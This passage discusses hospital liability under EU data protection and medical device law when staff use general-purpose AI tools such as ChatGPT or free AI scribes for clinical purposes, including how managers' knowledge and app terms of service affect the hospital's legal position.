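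**European Union.** Data protection law places most duties on the hospital as controller, including the duty to take suitable security measures. National law governs injury claims, so outcomes may differ between countries such as Sweden and Italy. Petersson and colleagues point out that EU device law requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass a conformity assessment, which general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have not done. A hospital's permission alone would therefore not be enough to authorize clinical use of these general-purpose tools.

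Managers' knowledge can matter in all of these places. If they knew that a clinic was recording patients with a free AI scribe and did nothing, the hospital will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable precautions. The hospital is also unlikely to recover the cost from the vendor, because the only contract may be the terms a doctor accepted when downloading the app.
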